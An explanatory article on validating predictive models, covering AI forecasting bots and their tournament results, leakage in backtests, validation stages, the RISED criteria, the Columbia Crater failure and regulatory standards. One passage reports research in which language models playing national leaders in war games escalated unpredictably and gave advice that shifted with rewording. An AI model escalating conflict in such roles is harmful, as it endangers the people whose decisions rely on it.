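The researchers tested this on applications to 199 New York City high school programmes. To rule out other explanations, they simulated admissions under fixed rules and trained a separate model for each programme on the 2021 applicants. They then replaced a growing share of those applicants with ones from 2022. Accuracy fell even for the remaining 2021 students, because the 2022 applicants changed who got in. It barely fell for programmes with a single ranking if the model also ranked applicants and filled the available places. It fell further for programmes that combined several rankings. When the researchers simulated schools with unlimited places, accuracy stayed roughly constant.

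This is a relation shift, although neither the schools nor the individual students have changed. New York's own tool for applicants avoids it by simulating the schools' rules on assumed applicant pools. That works only where the rules are known, and they usually aren't for job interviews or selective colleges.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasting a strike can change the chance that it happens, whereas forecasting a storm does not change the storm's path. Suppose the chance of a strike at a port is 40%, and managers will improve their pay offer if they see a forecast above 25%, which would cut the chance to 10%. No published forecast can then match the actual chance of a strike, because any number above 25% lowers the chance to 10% and any other number leaves it at 40%.

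A forecaster could give two conditional forecasts of a strike, 40% if managers leave their offer unchanged and 10% if they improve it. Only one condition will be met, so nobody can check the other forecast. Past strikes are also a poor guide to the effect of a better offer. Managers tend to improve offers when a strike already looks likely, so strikes may be more common after better offers even if the offers prevent some of them.

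Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. This is a serious weakness for go or no-go decisions, because the decision-maker needs to know what will happen with and without the action. At the time of the post, researchers were preparing a new test.

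Wars between great powers are also hard to forecast because there are few past cases. If 80 years have passed without such a war, and the annual chance has been constant, the record is compatible at the 95% confidence level with any chance up to about 3.7% a year. Forecasts of 0.1% and 3% a year are therefore both consistent with it.

### How a language model makes a forecast

AI forecasters are usually general-purpose language models inside a program that guides them through research and estimation. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs tournaments for these programs, called bots, under the name FutureEval. Suppose a port asks a bot whether its dockers will strike before 1 June. The question must state what counts as a strike and which source will determine the answer.

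The bot then looks for evidence. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several news and web searches at once and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, according to its developer's description, relayed by Metaculus. Bots can read material that few people would attempt. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the company Preseen, describes how the company's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

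Next, the model estimates a probability. Metaculus instructs its own bots to first write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario leading to each answer. It also instructs them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

Most successful forecasting bots make each forecast several times, often with models from different companies, and combine the results. If five runs put the chance of a strike at 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7% and the mean is about 11%. The median limits the influence of an outlying run, whether that run misread an article or found something the others missed.

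Many forecasting bots recalibrate their estimates. If a bot's past estimates were too close to 50%, Platt scaling might multiply the log odds by 1.3, which turns 7% into 3.3%. If a port should divert ships when the chance of a strike is above 5%, that correction reverses the decision, even though the developer will have fitted it mostly to questions about subjects other than strikes.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, finds that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. Winners averaged about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. These figures come from a survey of developers, so the extra calls may not have caused the better scores.

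### How the bots compare with expert forecasters

In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question (*Foresight Arena*, 2026). By late 2026 the best bots were close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

FutureEval compares a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams forecast the same open questions, and the bots cannot see the Pros' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average scores against the Pros, where zero means the teams did equally well.

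| Season | Bots' score | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last two results do not prove that the bot team and the Pros are equal. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 across 99 shared questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individual bots were weaker than the team, and in the summer four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. Adding more bots eventually made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

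An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered events no more than four months ahead. The cup also rewards forecasters for how long their predictions stay close to the answer, which may favour a bot that can check the news at any hour.

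ForecastBench, the other main test, splits its questions evenly between markets and datasets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions. The institute noted that its superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on adjusting for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing the AI systems with a human score that is two years old. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

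A more basic problem is that ForecastBench shows participants a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price as the forecast. In the table, 100 is a perfect score and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
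|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. A port that can look up a market price for its question should therefore use that price as the baseline for judging other forecasts. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, which is some evidence that bots can beat markets. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and bots that lose money get much less publicity.

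### Why tests on past questions flatter the systems

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test a bot on questions whose answers are already known. The bot may then find the answer instead of predicting it. A language model trained on text from 2025 has probably read who won an election in 2024. Telling the model to ignore this does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models that had to pretend not to know the outcome differed by 52% from those of models that really did not know.

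Searches also leak answers, because a search engine may give the wrong date for an article, or a page from before the event may have later updates. *AIA Forecaster*, whose developers claimed parity with superforecasters, was tested partly on past ForecastBench rounds, and the developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A bot reads many results for each question. If it read 20 and the leaks were scattered at random, 28% of questions would have at least one leak.

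A few leaked answers can make a model's forecasting results look impressive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters beat the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. One of those models scored 0.102. If leaks had given such a model the answers to one question in six, it would have matched the superforecasters.

Tests on past questions can also mislead when researchers recalibrate only the AI system's forecasts. In one well-known claim, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system's lead depended on recalibrating its forecasts but not the crowd's, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce it.

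Recording forecasts while the questions are still open, and sealing them until the outcomes are known, ensures that a model can't find the answers in its training data or on a web page. FutureEval and ForecastBench both work this way. However, a bot can still copy a market price.

### Consistency and wording

Inconsistent probabilities reveal some forecasting errors before the outcome is known. The probabilities of a strike and of no strike must sum to 100%. A strike before June cannot be more likely than a strike before December, and a strike together with a storm cannot be more likely than a strike with or without a storm.

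Suppose a port operator will divert ships if the chance of a strike is above 5%. Asked whether there will be a strike, a bot gives 4%. Asked whether there will be no strike, it gives 90%, which implies a 10% chance of a strike. The operator would divert ships after the second question but not after the first. Making the answers consistent doesn't settle the decision, because the result depends on the method. Averaging 4% and 10% gives 7%, which is above the threshold, but scaling up the original answers until they sum to 100% gives a 4.3% chance of a strike, which is below it.

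In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions between a forecaster's probabilities by how much a bettor could earn from them. If a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning an election, someone who bets against both is certain to profit. In their tests, systems with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The check doesn't require outcomes, so it can be used for rare events. But a forecaster that gives an event a 1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening passes the check even if the true chance of the event is 20%.

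The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the question. Metaculus tuned one model's instructions to make its forecasts match those of the human community. In live use, the tuned version averaged 2.76 points per question, while the original averaged 4.71. The port should therefore ask its question in several equivalent forms before relying on the answer.

### Relying on one forecast of a rare event

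Metaculus now offers Autocast, a tool that will forecast almost any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes asking it for the probability of a war between the US and China. The bots' tournament results are little help in judging whether to trust the answer.

Errors in low probabilities barely change tournament scores. Suppose two bots give the same forecasts on 98 questions, but on the last one the first gives a war a 2% chance and the second gives it 10%. If no war follows, their average Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. Yet a port that diverts ships when the chance of war exceeds 5% would divert them under the second forecast but not the first.

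A large benchmark could better test forecasts close to 0% or 100%. On ForecastBench, some AI entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions, and half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. With 1,500 independent forecasts of about 2%, a tester could measure the true frequency to within about 0.7 points. A plot of calibration at each level of probability would therefore be more useful to the port than a ranking. However, most such questions ask whether an ordinary trend will continue, so good calibration on them is weak evidence of good calibration on questions about wars. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far lean towards the shortest horizons.

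Developers who want to win tournaments can also have a reason to distort low probabilities. About 38% of the autumn 2025 winners capped their forecasts, because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. If a bot never forecasts a probability below 3%, a port that relies on it and moves its most exposed ships whenever the risk reaches 1% would move them every day.

Bots also make basic errors. Developers report bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and gave a near-certain answer, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in units. Such an error lowers the average score only slightly over hundreds of questions, but a single decision could depend entirely on the faulty forecast. Comparing AI forecasts from several companies helps to catch these errors, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from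 three companies alongside those of human experts. However, bots that use the same underlying models and news can make the same mistake.

A forecasting bot that has done well on open questions deserves more trust than a human expert with no track record, who is often the alternative. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, published by Hürriyet Daily News, reports that customers of AI forecasting startups already include hedge funds, and that one such company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. A sensible port facing a go or no-go decision would use the bot's research, but would rely on its probability estimate alone only if every plausible value, say from 1% to 10%, led to the same decision.

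### Conflict early warning and military advice

Conflict forecasting has a better public record than most political forecasting because researchers count the deaths in armed conflicts by place and month. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of those deaths up to three years ahead. For its 2023/24 prediction challenge, research teams submitted probability distributions for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench, which tests general-purpose bots, draws some of its questions from ACLED, a database of conflict events.

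A model can score well in this field without giving any warning. Suppose 20 of 200 countries were at war last month, 19 of them still are, and two new wars have begun. A rule that every country will stay as it was catches 19 of the 21 wars with one false alarm, but it misses both new ones. Mueller and Rauh call predicting new wars "the hard problem" because a history of violence is the best predictor and these countries have none. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), they found that the topics in newspaper articles helped with such cases. Anyone deciding whether to evacuate staff based on an early warning needs to know the system's hits and false alarms in countries that were at peace.

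Military decision aids are harder for outsiders to judge because their users rarely publish predictions alongside outcomes. Much of the public research on language models as military advisers uses simulated crises, which can show how a model behaves but not whether its predictions come true. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of countries in a war game, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had models recommend actions in their own words during a simulated crisis. The models' advice differed in substance between runs, and for most of them, rewording the request without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than rerunning the same request did. Newer models may be more consistent, but a commander would need results from the same test on the system in use.

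## How a predictor is validated before and after it is used

A seller of storm forecasts will usually show a port's managers how well its model did on past storms. That score can be very informative or nearly worthless, depending on how the seller tested the model. Each of the five common stages of testing comes closer to the conditions in which the port would use the forecasts, and usually costs more than the one before.

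### From held-out cases to a randomised trial

The easiest stage is a held-out test. The developer sets aside some of the past cases, such as a random fifth, trains the model on the rest and scores it on the cases it has not seen. This shows whether the model learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. But the held-out cases come from the same years, instruments and port as the training data, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in any other setting. The score is also inflated if the developer tries many versions and reports the best. If 20 versions are equally good and chance moves each one's AUC by about 0.02 independently, the best will look nearly 0.04 better than it is.

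Testing a model on data from a later period than its training data is stricter. For example, the developer might train the model on storms up to 2018 and test it on storms since then. This can reveal the effect of gradual changes, such as new instruments or warmer seas, but only those that occurred before the test period ended.

External validation usually tests a model at other sites, where good models can fail. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, studied by Kovacheva and colleagues (2025), that predicted severe bleeding after childbirth. The model had performed well in development, but its AUC fell to 0.60 on the 87,662 deliveries used for external validation. Refitting it to local data raised the AUC to 0.75, so the inputs still contained useful information, but the weights it had originally learned did not suit the new data. A hospital that refits a model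 in this way has in effect built a new one and must test it again on fresh cases.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people making the decisions. This can expose problems that historical records conceal, such as data that arrive late, incomplete or in the wrong units. A port testing a storm model might find that forecasts arrive eight hours before a storm, when its ships need twelve hours to leave. It would also learn how many alarms to expect each month. Because the decision-makers don't see the forecasts, the forecasts can't change the outcomes, and the port can score them fairly. But this also means the trial can't show whether anyone would act on them.

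Only a randomised trial directly tests whether having the predictor improves decisions. Researchers randomly assign cases to people with or without the predictor and compare the results. An accurate predictor may make no difference because staff already knew what it predicted, or because they ignored it. Such trials are large; for example, one needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%.

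Doctors who use the predictor for one patient may treat the next one differently even without it, so researchers often randomise whole wards instead of individual patients. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the trial needs about twice as many patients as one that randomises individuals. The result applies to the combination of predictor, threshold and staff that was tested, and may not hold if the hospital changes any of them.

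A model can pass all the stages before the trial by accurately predicting the wrong outcome. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a US risk score, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients with poor access to care had lower spending, so the score steered them away from programmes that would have helped them. Its spending predictions were calibrated within groups, so checking them against actual spending could not have exposed the problem.

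### How the answer leaks into the data

Leakage occurs when a model's training or test data contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the decision is made. Suppose a port's records list how many berths were empty each day, and the port emptied its berths whenever a storm was coming. A model trained on these records could learn to predict storms from empty berths, and it would score very well on held-out days. In use, the berths would stay full until someone decided to close the port, so the model would predict calm weather until then.

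One of the datasets used to test RISED contains a medical example of this. The model predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes, and its inputs included HbA1c, a blood measurement doctors use to make that diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.839 for a model that predicted diabetes without HbA1c in a different survey. The surveys differ in other ways, so HbA1c may not account for the whole gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model in use might not have the measurement before the diagnosis. Whether an input leaks therefore depends on when someone will use the prediction.

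Splitting the data carelessly can also cause leakage. Two forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm are nearly identical, so a random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data. The same can happen with two hospital stays by one patient. Developers avoid this by keeping all records from the same storm or patient together in one set. They also need to choose inputs, fill in missing values and set thresholds without looking at the test cases.

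Weather data contain a less obvious leak. ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at noon UTC uses observations made up to nine hours later. A test that starts a forecast from that estimate therefore gives the model a little information from the future, which a port would not have. Starting from the estimates forecasters had at the time removes this advantage.

The general safeguard is to fix the moment of decision and remove everything recorded after it from the predictor's inputs. A silent trial is a further check because the outcomes do not yet exist when the predictor runs. Sealing a language model's forecasts before an election similarly prevents it from looking up the winner.

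### The rule of three

Even a clean test may be too small to support a claim that failures are very rare. If a predictor's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3,

and since ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small,

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, *n* trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. If the developer fixes the model after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

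Only actual storms can show whether a predictor misses them, just as only actual disruptions can in a fusion machine. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 storms without a miss. At a port where a storm follows a tenth of the predictions, that means 30,000 predictions, or almost 600 years at one a week. Even a predictor that misses only 1 storm in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 3,000.

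### When the event is too rare to count

A port with too few storms of its own can pool records with other ports. Pooling assumes that the predictor fails for similar reasons at all of them, and a single hurricane that hits five ports does not count as five independent trials. The port can also ask the developer to leave the most extreme known storms out of the training data and test the model on them, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. This test shows how the method performs on unfamiliar extremes, but not how often the final model will fail.

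Testers can simulate as many storms as they want. They might take past hurricanes, shift their tracks towards the port and see whether the predictor raises the alarm. Thousands of simulated trials without a failure can show that the software handles such cases correctly, but they only support an estimate of the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out whatever makes real storms hard to predict, more trials will not show how often the predictor fails on real storms.

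Another approach is to combine two predictors, each of which needs only modest evidence. If each misses none of 150 storms, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 2% on its miss rate. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same storm at most once in 2,500. But the two may fail together, for example because they use the same satellite data. If a tenth of one predictor's misses had a cause that also made the other miss, both could miss about 1 storm in 420.

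A port can also let the model trigger extra closures but never cancel one that the existing procedure requires. Misses should then be no more common than before, provided the staff don't relax their own watch. The remaining risk is unnecessary closures, which are frequent enough to measure within a few seasons. However, the model can then never save money by keeping the port open.

### RISED, a set of pass-or-fail tests

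Reporting standards generally specify what researchers should publish about a model, but not how good it has to be. RISED (Reliability, Inclusivity, Sensitivity, Equity and Deployability) is an attempt to set numerical limits that a medical model should meet before a silent trial. It has eight pass-or-fail criteria. It also includes a measure of how well predictions match medical need, but for information only, because the result depends heavily on how one measures need.

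| Criterion | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Average share of decisions that flip after harmless changes to the input | Under 5% |
| Correlation between patients' risk rankings before and after each change | Above 0.95 |
| Gap in AUC between the best and worst subgroups | At most 0.05 |
| Expected calibration error in each subgroup | At most 0.10 |
| Largest share of decisions that flip when the threshold moves between 10% and 90% | At most 10% |
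| Share of patients within five points of the threshold | At most 15% |
| Average time to process a batch of patients | At most 0.5 seconds |
| Share of patients whose most influential input is one of the top three overall | At least 80% |

For the main measures, the software repeatedly draws random samples from the test cases to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more cases. Because running eight tests makes at least one false result more likely, the framework also applies a stricter standard of significance. A tester needs about 1,500 cases to detect a flip rate one percentage point away from the 5% limit.

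Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the criteria to models they had trained on seven sets of patients, one of them artificial. No model passed all eight. Every failure and inconclusive result came from the three criteria in this table:

| Patients | Test cases | AUC | Flips after harmless changes | AUC gap between subgroups | Flips when the threshold moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2,000 | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
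| Heart disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| Diabetes, 130 hospitals | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| Heart disease survey, 2024 | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| Diabetes survey, 2023 | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| Diabetes survey with blood tests, 2021–2023 | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
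| Heart disease telephone survey, 2024 | 8,978 | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |

On the artificial patients, three kinds of model had almost the same AUC (0.955 to 0.963), but harmless changes flipped 6.4% of one model's decisions and only 1.9% of another's. Some of the subgroup gaps are uncertain because they include small groups. The gap of 0.328, for example, includes groups with about 14 and 26 people in the test data, although the framework's rule is to disregard groups smaller than 30. Without them the gap was 0.221, still too large to pass.

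The limit on moving the threshold is harder to defend because it penalises a model for giving intermediate probabilities, which may be correct. The well-calibrated storm model A forecast 2% on 800 occasions and 42% on 200. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% changes its decision on 20% of occasions, so it fails. Model C, whose forecasts were a tenth of model A's, passes because none of them reaches 10%. It also passes the calibration criterion, with an error of 0.09, although a port that relied on it would never close.

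The flip test can also be too easy to pass. In the 2024 heart disease survey, only 7.5% of people had the disease, so few predictions would be close enough to a threshold of 50% to flip. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the limits starting values that users should adjust. A port would have to set the range of thresholds around its own 5%. All seven tests also used a random held-out sample, so they belong to the earliest stage of validation. Nobody has yet shown that models which pass RISED do better in hospitals.

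### Columbia and the limits of a tested range

A model can pass its tests and still mislead people who use it outside the range those tests covered, as happened at NASA in January 2003. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers had to judge whether the shuttle could safely return through the atmosphere.

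They used Crater, an equation that predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its developers had calibrated it on pieces of debris of about three cubic inches. The accident board's best estimate was that the foam was 400 times larger, and it could have been up to 640 times larger, according to the copy of the board's report published by Spaceflight Now. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to extreme heat.

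The engineers discounted this alarming result. In tests with small debris, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so they regarded it as conservative. They also reasoned that a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which Crater did not account for, would stop the foam. For the wing's leading edge, they used a similar equation that others had calibrated on ice in 1984. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one scenario had the foam striking at 21 degrees. Because foam is lighter than ice, the engineers judged that it would not get through.

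No tests on debris of this size supported either correction. The board also reported that the analyst had little experience with Crater and that nobody fully explained the assumptions or their uncertainty to the managers. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge.

Crater's tendency to overestimate damage from small debris was no evidence about its errors for large debris. The team needed new information and had wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when they would usually have had to prove it was safe. In the port's terms, the model should have abstained and the managers should have sought a referral, but they treated the lack of a trustworthy prediction as permission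 to go.

### NASA's standard for models

NASA later wrote a standard on the credibility of models, partly in response to the board's findings. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. Developers must record a model's permissible uses and its domain of validation, which is the range of conditions in which tests have shown the model's results to be close enough to reality. Analysts must compare the proposed use with that record before using a model.

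If analysts use a predictor beyond its permitted uses or tested range, they must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this may affect them. They must also give decision makers an estimate of the uncertainty or tell them plainly that no estimate exists. Under these rules, managers would have received the Crater result with a warning that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces.

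How strictly a project must follow the standard depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the model influences the decision, each rated from 1 to 5. The model's influence is highest when there is no other information. NASA's suggested matrix calls for full compliance when a model is the only evidence for a decision with at least moderate consequences. If ample test data from the real system are available, the model has little influence, and the matrix leaves compliance to the managers' discretion even when the consequences could be catastrophic.

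Analysts also rate the model and its results from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. For validation, a 2 means the main outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. A 4 means all outputs agree with data from the real system, in its real environment, over its full range of operation. NASA advises against combining the ratings, since a good score for documentation can't make up for a poor one for validation. The standard sets no minimum rating, so its protection depends on managers reading the warnings and being willing to act on them.

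NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies the standard. Describing a tested range is harder for a neural network than it was for Crater, because debris has a size, a speed and an angle, while a weather map contains millions of numbers. A simple warning can still help. For example, the version of FourCastNet that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones could have come with a note that its training data included no tropical pressure below 988 hPa.

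### Requirements for drugs, high-risk systems and aircraft

The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug decisions centers on the same two ideas, influence and consequence. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will be available. It then assesses the model's risk, plans tests to match that risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

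In one FDA example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model predicts which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose without overnight monitoring. The prediction alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. Mistakes could still harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before release, which lowers the model's influence and therefore its risk. If a model proves inadequate, the company can add other evidence like these measurements, test the model more thoroughly, or narrow its context of use.

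The framework does not cover drug discovery (Hogan Lovells, *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use*), so a company can choose which compounds to study without it. The guidance dates from January 2025 and was still a draft in February 2026 (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*). A mid-2026 copy of FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists no later version of the guidance, but it does include guiding principles from January 2026.

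Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software for emergency patient triage, to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups, and protect it against manipulated data. If a system keeps learning in use, they must limit feedback loops, in which its own outputs distort the data it later learns from.

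The article gives no figure for "appropriate", which leaves much to technical standards and the provider's own judgement. The duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Aviation shows why regulators can't rely on testing alone. On a large airliner, the probability of a catastrophic failure must be below about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Regulators therefore also require backup systems and a disciplined design process. Developers must trace each part of the software to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the individual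 weights of a neural network.

*Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published in November 2025, proposes a way to fill this gap. Developers would define the conditions in which an AI system may operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and check that the system stays within them during use. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. A port that buys storm forecasts may fall under none of these regimes, but it can ask the seller to state the permitted uses, the tested range and the accuracy within that range.

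### When acting hides the outcome

Checking a predictor can become harder once people act on it, because many actions prevent the predicted event. Closing a port doesn't stop a storm, so the port can still check its storm forecasts after acting on them. But suppose a model predicts which of the port's 1,000 crane cables will snap within a year. It flags 100 cables, of which 40 would snap if left in place. Of the 900 it doesn't flag, 9 would snap. The port replaces all 100 flagged cables, and none of the new ones snaps.

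The port's records now show 100 alarms with no failures and 9 failures with no alarm. The model caught 40 of 49 failures, but in these records it seems to have missed every one. If a new cable costs 0.1 million and a snapped one costs 2 million, following the model cost 10 million and prevented losses of 80 million. A manager who judged the model by the records would switch it off. Retraining it on those records would be worse, because it would learn that the most worn cables are the safest.

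Other decisions reveal the outcome of only one option. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a company that abandons a drug rarely finds out whether it would have worked. Managers can see the bad loans and failed drugs they approved but not the good ones they turned down, so those who respond only to visible mistakes will keep making their thresholds stricter. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a similar gap in medical records, which document the care that patients received but seldom the care that doctors decided against.

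### Ways to keep checking, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to ignore a few alarms at random and record what happens. This costs least near the threshold, which for the cables is a 5% risk of failure (the 0.1 million cost of replacement divided by the 2 million cost of a failure). Leaving a cable with an 8% risk in place costs an average of 0.06 million more than replacing it, so a sample of 200 would cost 12 million, compared with 140 million for 200 cables with a 40% risk. The port would also learn most about risks near the threshold, where a small error in the prediction can change its decision. Doctors, though, can't withhold a treatment from patients when they have good reason to think it will help.

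Validation is often safer when it uses evidence that the action does not destroy. The port could test the old cables under load after removing them, and a doctor could take a blood sample before starting treatment. Each case needs its own test, however, and the test may not measure exactly the same thing as the predicted event. For example, a cable that breaks in a laboratory might have lasted another year on the crane.

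If staff sometimes ignore alarms, an analyst can use those cases to estimate how often flagged equipment would fail if left alone. Suppose the port replaced 80% of the cables that had a certain forecast and left the other 20% in place. Each cable left in place then represents five, so the analyst counts its outcome five times. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the cables left in place were no sounder than the others with the same forecast. If a mechanic had looked at them and judged them safe without recording it, the estimate would be too low. The method can't be used if the port replaced every flagged cable, because there would be no outcomes to count.

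A company with many sites can introduce the predictor at a few sites at a time, in random order, and compare the sites using it with those still waiting. This measures the effect of using the predictor, which matters more than its accuracy. However, some sites have to wait for a tool that may prevent harm. The comparison ends once the last site starts using the predictor.

Operators can also monitor the inputs and the number of alarms without knowing any outcomes. This would catch the loss of an important measurement. For example, the 2024 telephone survey behind one of the RISED tests no longer included questions about high blood pressure or cholesterol, so an older model that needed those answers could not have been used without changes. But operators can't detect a relation shift by monitoring inputs.

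Correcting such a problem usually means changing the model, and the old version's test results can't be assumed to apply to the new one. The developer can rerun the old tests quickly if it has kept the cases and has not used them to make the change, but a new silent trial takes months. An operator therefore has to weigh the harm from a known fault against the risk of switching to a model that has hardly been tested, and should keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

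## Decision rules for launches, storms and other physical hazards

When a launch team delays a launch because of a nearby cloud, nobody learns whether lightning would have struck the rocket. Launch teams therefore have few outcomes to estimate the chance of a strike from, and they base the final decision on fixed rules instead.

### The ten lightning rules

Weather officers at Cape Canaveral check ten lightning rules before every launch, whatever the type of rocket. The rules cover both natural lightning and lightning that a rocket triggers by flying through a strong electric field. As Space Launch Delta 45 explains, triggered lightning needs a much weaker field than natural lightning does, so a cloud that has produced no lightning can still be dangerous. Apollo 12 survived triggered lightning in 1969, but a triggered strike in 1987 led to the loss of an uncrewed Atlas-Centaur rocket.

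Two of the ten rules concern lightning near the flight path and the electric field at the ground. Seven concern places where charge can build up: cumulus clouds, thick clouds, disturbed weather, smoke plumes, the debris clouds that thunderstorms leave behind, and thunderstorm anvils, with separate rules for attached and detached ones. The tenth concerns charge the rocket picks up from friction with cloud particles. Depending on the rule, officers consider factors such as distance, time, cloud temperature and the rocket's speed.

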